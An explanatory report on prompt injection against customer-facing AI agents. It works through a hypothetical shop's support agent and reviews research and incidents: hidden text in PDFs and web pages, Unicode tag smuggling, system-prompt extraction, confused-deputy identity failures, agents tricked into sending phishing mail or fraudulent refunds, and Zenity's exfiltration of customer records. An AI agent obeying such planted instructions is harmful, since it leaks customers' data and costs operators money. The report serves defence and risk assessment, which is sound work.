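# Prompt injection in customer-facing AI agents: documents, web pages and chat, the limits of filtering, and how remaining risk is tested

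## What is prompt injection, and why are customer-facing agents exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though neither the company running the software nor the person using it intended this. Ordinary sentences can be enough, so the attacker need not break into a server or write any code. Security specialists have used this name since 2022, and the problem still has no complete fix.

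When a chatbot can only reply, a successful injection usually just produces a bad reply. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so it can also act, for example by looking up an order or sending an email. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that prompt injection is older than agents but that agents make it far more serious, because a successful attack can now change a company's internal systems or have effects in the real world.

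A hypothetical retailer sells household goods online. Its support agent works in a chat window on the shop's website, and anyone can use it without logging in. The agent reads receipts that customers upload, opens product pages, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to £50 without staff approval, and sends email from the shop's address. The retailer is the *operator*, the company that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does.

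### One cycle of the agent

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and attaches the receipt. The agent's model only takes in text (and, for some models, images) and produces text, so everything it needs has to be in its *context window*, the text it reads at one time. The retailer's standing instructions come first: be polite, refund damaged goods within 30 days, never discuss another customer's order. The customer's message and the contents of the receipt follow.

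The model then produces either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, here the order lookup and an order number. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the order record to the end of the same context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. It might call the refund tool on this pass and the email tool on the next, and the loop ends when it writes a message to the customer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps, including an optional search of a stored knowledge base at the start and optional written reasoning before the tool call.

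Each result becomes input for the next decision. If the agent opens a product page to check a model number, the text on that page is still in the context window when the model decides about the refund.

### No dependable line between instructions and data

A developer wants the model to follow the retailer's instructions and use the receipt only as information. Most systems attempt this by placing markers in the context window to show where the operator's text ends and where the user's message or a tool's result begins. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary program receives different kinds of input through separate channels, while an agent keeps them all in one memory, separated only by these markers. The model processes everything as one sequence. It is trained to give weight to the markers, but nothing in its construction forces it to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye,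 Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured the internal states of several models and found that they identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, even when the markers indicate a different speaker.

Part of the reason is how a language model first processes text. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the operator's policy or in a stranger's upload, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build this distinction into the embeddings. Their method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different embedding when it arrives as data. They trained six small open models, of roughly 7 to 13 billion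 parameters, with and without this change.

On one standard test of injections hidden in text, it cut the average *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%. None of the training was aimed at resisting attacks, so these figures probably understate what the idea could do in combination with other measures, but they are far from the guarantee a developer would want.

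The method also assumes that somebody knows in advance which text is data. That works for an email program, where the contents of incoming mail are always data, and Zverev and colleagues leave general-purpose chat assistants outside their scope. The assumption is harder to apply to the retailer's chat window. "Please refund my kettle" is a request that the agent should act on, within limits, but it comes from someone the retailer has no reason to trust. Wang and colleagues follow the usual convention and class the user's prompt as trusted input, which suits a personal assistant working for its owner but not a shop's agent that anyone on the internet can message.

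### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Early web applications built each query by inserting the visitor's input into a template, then sent the result to the database. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the field meant for a surname, for example, and the database would run the rest of the input as a command.

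Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, also called prepared statements. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that the programmer fixes the query in advance and leaves placeholders for the data. The database has already determined which part is the command when the visitor's text arrives, so it treats any SQL in a surname as part of the name.

The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of prompt injection reasonably well but is less useful for finding a fix. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls this a similar flaw to the one behind SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber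 Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people with experience in web security to misjudge what will help. David C points out that a database handles instructions and data in inherently different ways, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model has no separate route for data because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

On this view, the usual countermeasures all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. They include training the model to prioritize its instructions, marking which text is data, and running *filters*, separate programs or models that label text as acceptable or malicious. David C expects these measures to make attacks less likely to succeed, but thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His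 forecast is based on how present models work, and research such as ASIDE could eventually weaken it, but it has held so far. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many developers follow, still advised designers in August 2026 to assume that the boundary around a model's instructions will eventually fail.

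David C would replace the comparison with another idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that has more authority than the people it serves, and that one of them gets to use that authority for their own ends. The retailer's agent fits the description because it can issue refunds and visitors cannot, so a visitor who wants one has to get the agent to issue it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". An operator therefore has to plan for attacks that succeed, and ask what the worst result would be if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly. If that result is unacceptable, the task may be a poor one for a language model.

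The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. The flaw was public knowledge in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, few of which had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better habits, even though the flaw had a known fix.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *direct* injection, the person using the agent types the text. In *indirect* injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling it to approve the application, and the system complies.

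NIST distinguishes the two slightly differently, by who the attacker is. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. In an indirect attack, it is a third party, and the primary user is often the person harmed. The two tests usually agree, but they give different answers when the retailer's customer adds an instruction to a receipt before uploading it. This is direct injection by NIST's test, because the customer is the primary user, but indirect by route, because the instruction arrives inside a document. The route is the more useful test for an operator, who has to decide which inputs to check and may not know who wrote them.

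The indirect form entered the research literature in February 2023. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and so affect other people's sessions remotely. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run untrusted code. The products they tested belong to an earlier generation, but agents still retrieve text from strangers in much the same way. Of the 37 papers on injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern the indirect form.

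A *jailbreak* instead targets the safety rules that a developer has built into the model itself. Talking the retailer's agent into explaining how to make a weapon is a jailbreak, while talking it into refunding an order that does not qualify is a direct injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, complained in March 2024 that people kept using one term for the other, in a post whose title says the two "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His test for prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by its developer. In January 2024, he had already criticized an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both jailbreaks and direct injections under a wider heading, "direct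 prompting attacks".

One message may attempt both, but the distinction matters in practice. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still lose the retailer money by issuing refunds it shouldn't, because a £40 refund doesn't break any safety rule. Whether the refund is wrong depends on the retailer's policy and the facts of the order.

### Who can attack, and who gets hurt

Four parties matter in the retailer's case. The operator writes the agent's instructions and grants its permissions. A customer has an account and a history of orders. An anonymous visitor has only the chat box. A third-party author has written something the agent reads, such as a manufacturer's product description or a review, but may never have opened the chat.

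The last three can all attack the agent. A customer might want a refund they aren't owed, and a visitor might want a stranger's address or an email that carries the shop's name. The third-party author can affect every conversation in which the agent opens the poisoned page, without knowing who the agent will be talking to. Customers can also deliver an attack by accident. Greshake and colleagues described people copying text from an attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot.

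A successful prompt injection can harm the operator, which pays for any improper refunds and is responsible for any leak. Customers may lose private data to a stranger, and even an anonymous visitor can be harmed if a planted instruction makes the agent recommend a fraudulent site. Allowing anonymous use also weakens some of the usual remedies. NIST's suggestions for dealing with direct attacks include banning abusive users and verifying identities, but neither does much against someone who never logged in and can open a new window.

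The Frontier Model Forum considers agents that deal with the public more exposed to untrusted input than those that work inside an organisation. How much harm that input can do depends on what the agent can access and do. In October 2025 Meta proposed a rule of thumb that an agent should do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) described and largely endorsed the rule in *Prompt injection*. The retailer's agent does all three, because it reads strangers' messages and files, sees order records, and sends money and email. Under Meta's rule it should not run without human approval or some other reliable check, but shops install such agents largely to spare their staff that work.

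Willison's one reservation was that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters, so an agent without access to them could act only where nothing important was at stake. If so, removing the order lookup would help the retailer less than it might hope, because the agent would still have all three properties. The refund tool is a sensitive system that can change things, and the open chat window lets in untrustworthy input.

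It is harder to establish how often attackers exploit all this. Practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year running, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers rarely tried or because operators failed to notice. How incidents are classified may also matter. In OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity identifies "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job requires, as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. It rose from sixth place to third.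 If a planted instruction led the retailer's agent to pay out a refund, the operator could reasonably log the incident as either prompt injection or excessive agency.

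## How do instructions in uploaded documents and web pages reach the agent?

When a customer uploads a receipt showing a logo, a date and a price, software converts the file into a form the retailer's AI model can read. Services do this in different ways, and the conversion determines which words enter the model's context window. These can include words that neither the customer nor the shop's staff has seen. Web pages go through a similar conversion.

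### From upload to context window

Suppose the kettle receipt is a PDF. Software can extract the text stored in the file, or it can draw each page as an image, as a PDF viewer does, and read the words from that. Reading the image requires either optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of letters into text, or a model that accepts images. A scanned receipt often contains no stored text, so extraction alone would return nothing.

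Two large vendors combine these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation page *PDF support*, the system converts each page of a PDF into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs, but for Word files and presentations OpenAI passes on only the text. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's system reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by another model, which the agent partly relies on.

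A receipt fits whole in the context window, but a long product catalogue may not, so software splits the catalogue into passages and stores them for searching. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval*, each passage is by default 800 tokens long and shares 400 of them with the next, so most sentences are stored twice. The software computes an embedding for each passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A search can therefore find a relevant passage even if it shares no words with the question. When a customer asks how to descale a kettle, the software copies the closest matches, up to ten by default, into the context window.

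The search ranks passages by relevance without checking whether their author can be trusted. An instruction planted in the catalogue has no effect until the search retrieves its passage in response to a customer's question. The model then receives that passage as one of several extracts, without the surrounding pages that might have made the instruction look out of place.

The same file can take different routes even within one product. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* says that a PDF attached to a prompt reaches the model as text and images, while a PDF saved among a project's files reaches it as text only. The product puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text straight into the context window. If a single document is longer than that, the model gets the beginning and has to search for the rest. (Length also matters to filters, which may read only part of a long document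 at a time.)

### Why the visible page and the extracted text can differ

A PDF stores the information for drawing a page separately from the information for recovering its text. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that this separation lets people search a document, copy from it or have a screen reader read it aloud, even when the fonts are unusual. But the PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the recovered text to agree, and extraction programs handle unclear cases differently. The standard was written before anyone fed extracted text to a language model, so nobody had much reason to worry about a mismatch.

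Liu and Ming identified 25 kinds of mismatch and built test documents for each. A document might contain a claim that did not appear on the visible page, and they tested whether a model would report the claim as part of the document. In March 2026 they tried this on seven commercial services that accept PDFs. They counted a service as exposed to a kind of mismatch if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. That is a low threshold, but in most of the exposed combinations at least eight of the ten attempts succeeded. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of the 25 kinds, and the worst to 21. When they removed the mismatch and left the rest of each document unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted claim.

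The planted text contained harmless claims and wrong answers but no commands. The result measures whether a model takes in unseen text and treats it as true, not whether it would obey an instruction that arrived the same way. Treating false text as true may be bad enough for the retailer, because an agent that reads a different price or date from the one visible on the page could approve the wrong refund without following any instruction.

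The choice of model mattered less than the software that handles documents before they reach it. Three Anthropic models of different ability were exposed to the same 15 mismatches, while one OpenAI model was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's cloud. An operator who tests a model in the vendor's chat window but deploys it through the API may therefore have tested a different system from the one customers use. These counts will soon be out of date, since vendors can change their document handling at any time.

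The best remedy Liu and Ming found is for the model to read only the page image, because text that isn't drawn on the page can't enter the context window that way. Google's Gemini 3 appeared to do this in its web chat, where it was exposed to none of the 25 mismatches in one-page documents, compared with 12 through the programming interface. With a long enough document, though, the web chat was exposed to 21. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to cheaper text extraction when there are many pages, and the user gets no sign of the change. Anthropic and OpenAI document supplying images and extracted text together, which improves accuracy, but the model still receives the extracted text.

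Processing time is an obstacle. In Liu and Ming's comparison, drawing the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF on average, while a scanner they wrote to look for suspicious structures in the file took less than 0.3 seconds. The scanner caught all 25 of their own test cases, but they had written a rule for each one. Its rules for hidden text flagged fewer than 0.5% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web. Its font rules flagged 6.8% of a collection of academic papers, so a shop would want to test the scanner on real receipts before rejecting anything automatically.

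Filters that look for hidden text cover only part of the problem. The one PDF extractor in the study that advertised protection against prompt injection removed some kinds of hidden text and let others through. In some of the 25 cases, a filter would have had no hidden text to find. Everything on the page was visible, but the extractor still returned different words or put them in a different order. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) likewise places the weakness in the step that prepares the document, and describes an earlier detector, PhantomLint, that looks for differences between what a person sees and what the model receives. It also cites studies in which hidden text changed the scores that language models gave to academic papers under review.

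### One customer's receipt and everyone's manual

The retailer's agent reads the kettle receipt during one conversation. If the receipt contains a planted instruction, the damage is limited to what the agent can do in that session, and the attacker has to upload another file to try again. The damage can still be expensive, but the retailer has a record of which conversation the file came from.

A file in a shared knowledge base can affect more than one conversation. If the retailer loads manufacturers' manuals into a searchable store so the agent can answer product questions, an instruction in one manual could affect every customer whose question retrieves that passage, for as long as the manual stays there. Staff may also trust the file more than they should because a colleague put it there.

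Deleting the manual may not end the problem immediately, because OpenAI warns that searches can still return content from a removed file for a short period. The service also lets operators label stored files and restrict a search to files with certain labels. OpenAI's examples use regions and dates, but an operator could also record who supplied each file and exclude suppliers' documents from the search when the agent is deciding on a refund.

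The boundary between the two cases depends on what the retailer does with old files. If it saves customers' uploads and past conversations in the same data store, perhaps so that the agent can look up how staff handled similar complaints, the agent can retrieve one customer's receipt in another customer's session. Messages from public forms and notes attached to payments carry the same risk once they are saved there.

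### How a web page becomes text, and who can write on it

When the agent opens a product page, a tool requests the page from the website's server. The server sends back headers, which are technical information for software, followed by HTML, which contains the page's text and the markup that controls its layout. A browser shows a person only part of this response, and the HTML can include developers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and text that the page's styling hides.

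The tool can then pass the page to the model as plain text with the markup removed, as HTML, as a structured outline of what a browser displays, or as a screenshot. A screenshot leaves out anything the browser didn't draw, much as a page image does for a PDF. Plain text is compact and easy to produce, but if the tool strips the markup without checking what was visible, hidden text looks the same as visible text.

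Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested how a page's format affects whether models follow instructions planted in it. They took 100 different injections from real web pages and gave 13 models each page in four formats to summarize. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with either HTML or a structured outline, and 0.2% with the server's full response, including headers. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the markup that a sentence was hidden from human readers, which are lost in plain text.

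The 0.2% rate is partly an artefact, because about a quarter of the trials with the full response ended in an error when the input was too long for some of the models. Small open models followed the instruction in 8% of plain-text trials, while commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials across all four versions. In six cases, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models only had to write a summary and had no tools, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would follow an injected instruction to issue a refund or send an email.

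Several kinds of people can put text on a web page. The site's owner controls all of it. Sellers and employers write their own listings on marketplaces and job boards, and customers write reviews and comments. Advertisers may fill part of the page with material that the owner never checks. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections in their main sample by origin and attributed 80.6% to site owners, 17.6% to people who had posted listings and similar content, and 1.8% to commenters and other users. They had no separate category for advertising.

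These shares could mislead the retailer. Its agent mostly opens pages on its own site, so the site owner is not the likely attacker. That leaves the product descriptions that manufacturers send in and the reviews that customers leave. Those groups account for few injections on the web as a whole, but the retailer can infer little about its own site from that. The 220 injections from commenters were also spread over 81 websites, while the 2,124 from listings came from only 25.

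### What cleaning can and cannot remove

An operator can clean text before the model reads it, and the simplest target is invisible characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* deals with one group of these, the "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Tag characters were designed to mark the language of a text, but many models can read words spelled out in them. An attacker can use them to hide an instruction in an email that looks ordinary to the person who receives it.

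Removing the characters takes little effort. The one minor side effect is that the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which depend on them, may show up as plain black flags. AWS warns that some widely shared cleaning code makes only one pass, and that in Java the code has to repeat the pass until the text stops changing. Even then, AWS recommends adding other defences.

Web pages contain more that can be removed. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of their injections in parts of the server's response that browsers never display, so a tool that discarded those parts would have stopped most of them, but it would also have lost useful information. Nearly 2,000 of the injections were in structured data, most of it in a format that websites provide for search engines. Online shops use that format to publish prices and stock levels, which a shop's agent may need to answer a customer.

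Cleaning checks which characters a text contains and whether a browser would display them, so it misses instructions written in ordinary visible prose. A kettle manual might tell the reader to unplug the appliance before filling it, or to return it to the shop for a refund if the lid is cracked. The agent should know about these instructions when a customer asks. A sentence planted to influence the agent can use the same grammar and vocabulary. A cleaner that deleted every instruction would ruin the manual, and it cannot delete only the malicious ones because it cannot judge what each sentence is for.

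Searching for suspicious phrases also flags harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases and found 31,206 matches, but when they checked the context, only about half were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A shop that deleted matching text from its knowledge base could lose its own security guidance.

Visible injections are still rare on the web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, of which only 236 were visible to someone viewing the page. This is not very reassuring, since people who plant instructions have had little reason to write them openly while hidden text still gets through.

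### What researchers have found on the open web

The widely repeated figure of a 32% rise in malicious injections comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published on 23 April. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and checked the results by hand. These later steps were needed because most of the phrase matches were harmless writing about prompt injection.

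Google sorted what remained by its apparent aim. Some were pranks, such as changing an AI assistant's tone of voice. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and some tried to keep AI agents off their sites. The malicious ones were attempts to steal data or destroy files on the user's computer. Google found few attempts at theft and thought the destructive examples it showed were unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking.

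The 32% is the relative increase in that malicious group between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish how many pages this represents, and the group seems to have been small, so the rise could reflect a modest number of new pages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because, it says, agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to cut their costs.

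Khodayari and colleagues give the counts that Google's post lacks. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Those pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million websites, or roughly one in 87,000. These counts are a minimum, because the phrase search would miss unfamiliar wording and languages other than English, and a site could show an injection only to AI agents and send the archive a clean page. The injections tend to last. Of the affected pages that also had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained one then.

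Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two other search services and sorted the resulting 15,387 injections by purpose. Some had more than one. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Protecting personal information or copyrighted text was a purpose of 4,093, and exposing visitors that were really AI programs was a purpose of 3,096. Promotion and other attempts to influence reputations accounted for 1,521. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, but their main targets included customer-support agents. Shopping was one of the subjects with a higher rate of injections, even on popular websites.

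Researchers disagree somewhat about how organised this is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint and reports that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Website owners could also easily have copied the templates from one another. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and many of them were pranks or attempts to keep AI programs away.

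On 6 July 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Finding these pages does not show whether any agent made a payment.

### Browser agents and criminal tools

The best-known browser-agent finding of July 2026 was a demonstration by the company Manifold Security. It showed that another extension installed in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, run one of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes this and three other pieces of research published within about ten days, including work on poisoned memory, where an attacker tampers with what an agent has stored for later.

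The flaw arose because Claude for Chrome waited for the user to click before starting a task but did not verify that the click came from a person. Manifold rated it as high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it would then read the data silently. The attack required the victim to have installed a hostile extension, and it used a forged click instead of injected text. It is closer to the confused deputy that David C describes than to a poisoned web page. It has little direct bearing on a shop's agent that runs on the shop's own servers, but matters more to customers who shop with their own browser agents.

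Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* on 13 August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This fits Google's forecast that attacks would become cheaper to carry out, and it suggests that some people expect to make money from them, though a tool in development is weaker evidence than a recorded theft. With such tools, an attacker would need little skill to plant an instruction in a supplier's document or a product page.

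## What can an anonymous visitor do through chat or a public form?

A visitor to the retailer's chat window gets an answer within seconds. If the agent refuses a refund, the visitor can reword the request and try again, without needing a third person to open a file or fall for a trick. An attacker who hides text in a web page, by contrast, has to wait for an agent to open it and may never learn what happened.

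A visitor can easily repeat a request, and because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, repetition raises the chance of success. Suppose a certain kind of request gets an undeserved refund once in a hundred tries. If the tries were independent, a visitor who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 tries would raise that to 95%. Real tries are not independent, since the visitor can learn from each refusal, which probably helps the attacker. David C expects attackers to need practice and suggests that operators watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. In an anonymous chat, though, the retailer might find hundreds of failures in its logs and be unable to tell that one person caused them.

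A visitor can use early attempts to find out what the agent can do. Akdag, in *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, reported at the 2026 DEF CON security conference that someone with a browser and no login could obtain a live support chatbot's full instructions and descriptions of its internal tools. The work was part of an authorised bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Leaked instructions may not hurt anyone directly, but the visitor can use a list of tools to choose what to target next.

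Here the attacker is the person using the agent, so the harm falls on the operator or on other customers. At the mild end, strangers can use a company's chatbot as free access to a paid AI service, as Brejlová describes in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* on the Czech site Lupa.cz. The security company Tenable demonstrated two more serious harms on an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. Tenable got the agent to disclose several customers' records and to enable financial fraud.

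### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is much older than language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the notes, the compiler wrote over the records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

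Hardy could not blame a particular line of code, because the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory could have stopped legitimate work. Each new exception made the rules harder to follow. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer who wanted notes saved somewhere would have to supply a capability for that place, and nobody could supply one for the billing file without already having it.

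The retailer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can look up every order because it serves every customer. When a visitor types in a stranger's order number, the agent requests the record, and the lookup tool returns it because the agent has permission. The only obstacle is the standing instruction never to discuss another customer's order. To follow it, the model has to work out who is asking from text that the visitor wrote.

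Ordinary software can establish who the customer is before the model runs. The customer logs in, the website records which account the session belongs to, and the lookup tool returns only that account's orders, whatever the model requests. The model never supplies the customer's identity, so no wording in the chat can change it. An anonymous visitor has no account, so the tool returns no orders. For people who bought without an account, the shop could email a link to the address on the order and have the website check that link. David C recommends a more general rule, that a model's privileges should be reduced to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

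Some shops have deployed chatbots without such a check. In a 2026 advisory, Tenable reported that a Yuma AI chatbot used by several online shops disclosed purchases and shipping addresses to anyone who entered a customer's email address or an order number. The visitor didn't need to log in or manipulate the model. Friends, colleagues and former partners all know a customer's email address, so it is weak proof of identity. Tenable listed no known solution.

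The same mistake occurs inside companies. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of authorised attacks on two workplace assistants in everyday use. The assistants carried out requests using service accounts with excessive permissions, rather than using the permissions of the employee who was asking. One powerful account is probably easier to set up than a separate check for every user, which may be why the problem is common.

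### Agents that mistook an attacker for a customer

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, earned over $50,000 in a few weekends by testing customer-service agents without automated scanning tools. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the findings, which he presented at DEF CON that year. He reached the agents mostly through chat windows and support email addresses. The agents could send email in their companies' names, and some could also read or change customers' accounts.

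One agent offered a common feature, emailing users a transcript of their chat, and also let them continue the conversation by email. It accepted the sender's address as proof of identity, even though senders can forge it. De Ceukelaire got the agent to send another person a phishing message (one meant to trick the reader into giving something away) from the company's real support address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would consider misuse of the transcript feature alone minor. It became serious once the agent also mistook the attacker for a customer.

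With other agents, the same confusion exposed private data. The agent looked up the account of the person who appeared to be writing, and the attacker received the answer. In some cases, a company's mail system could verify one address while the agent looked up the account for another. The mail check worked as designed, but it gave no protection because its result never reached the tool that fetched the data.

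An identity check outside the model also has to withstand guessing. One agent required a code sent to the customer's inbox before it would change a phone number, and De Ceukelaire found a way around the limit on guesses. On an automated telephone line, he took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, for which there are only 10,000 possibilities.

Staff approval offered limited protection because the employee who approves an agent's draft may see a different version of the customer's message from the one the agent read. In another of the article's examples, an agent issued a $4,200 refund because a message contained a made-up record of an earlier approval. Meta's rule of thumb allows human approval as a safeguard for agents like the retailer's, but approval helps only if staff can check the facts in a source the customer cannot write to.

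Ayoub and De Ceukelaire name almost none of the companies and say little about fixes. The bounties suggest that companies accepted at least some of the reports as genuine, but it is not always clear whether an example comes from a live service or is an illustration. The only outcome they give is for a flaw they reported in the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser, which could leak a sign-in code while helping someone reply to an email. The Chrome programme marked it "Won't Fix". Intigriti makes its money from bug bounties, and the article ends by inviting readers to take part in them.

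Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, argues that small-business owners need to check each action their chatbot can take separately, including looking up an order, updating a profile and emailing a transcript. The retailer, for example, could send transcripts only to the address on a logged-in customer's account.

### An open mailbox and a shopping app

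De Ceukelaire's agents confused one customer with another. An agent can also have access to far more data than any single customer should see. In 2025, the security company Zenity showed how much of that data a stranger could obtain. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had promoted.

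Anyone could send email to a mailbox that the agent monitored, and each message triggered the agent. The agent could read an internal file of account owners, fetch records from a customer database run by the software company Salesforce, and send email. It first revealed the names of its data sources and tools. It then emailed the attacker the whole file, followed by dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message. No employee had to click or approve anything.

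Zenity had connected its replica of McKinsey's agent to a Salesforce test environment with fictitious customers, and the stolen file had only about ten rows, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. McKinsey's own agent might have had protections that the replica lacked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's "sobering reading" for anyone planning to introduce such agents.

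Zenity told Microsoft about the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid an $8,000 bounty and issued a fix on 24 April, after which the original messages stopped working. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter for messages of this kind, and warned that other wordings would still succeed. Zenity researcher Sharbat told an audience that developers often filter what enters and leaves an agent, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools", according to SC Media. A check at that point could have stopped the agent from sending the database to an outsider, however the request was worded.

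Zenity Labs also advises operators to list the addresses allowed to trigger an agent. This suits an internal mailbox but is little use to a shop, which has to answer new customers. Zenity also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection for Copilot Studio. When promoting that product, it called the demonstration agent "misconfigured", which puts more responsibility on whoever set it up than on Microsoft. Zenity's researchers had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the open internet, according to the newsletter *Pwn the Enterprise*. A stranger could contact any of these agents, but many may have had nothing valuable to give away.

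The case closest to the retailer's agent has the weakest public evidence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports Rein Security's claims about an unnamed major retailer. That retailer's assistant helps shoppers find and compare products, and can retrieve content from other websites to do it. Rein says it used only the mobile app's public interface, with no special access.

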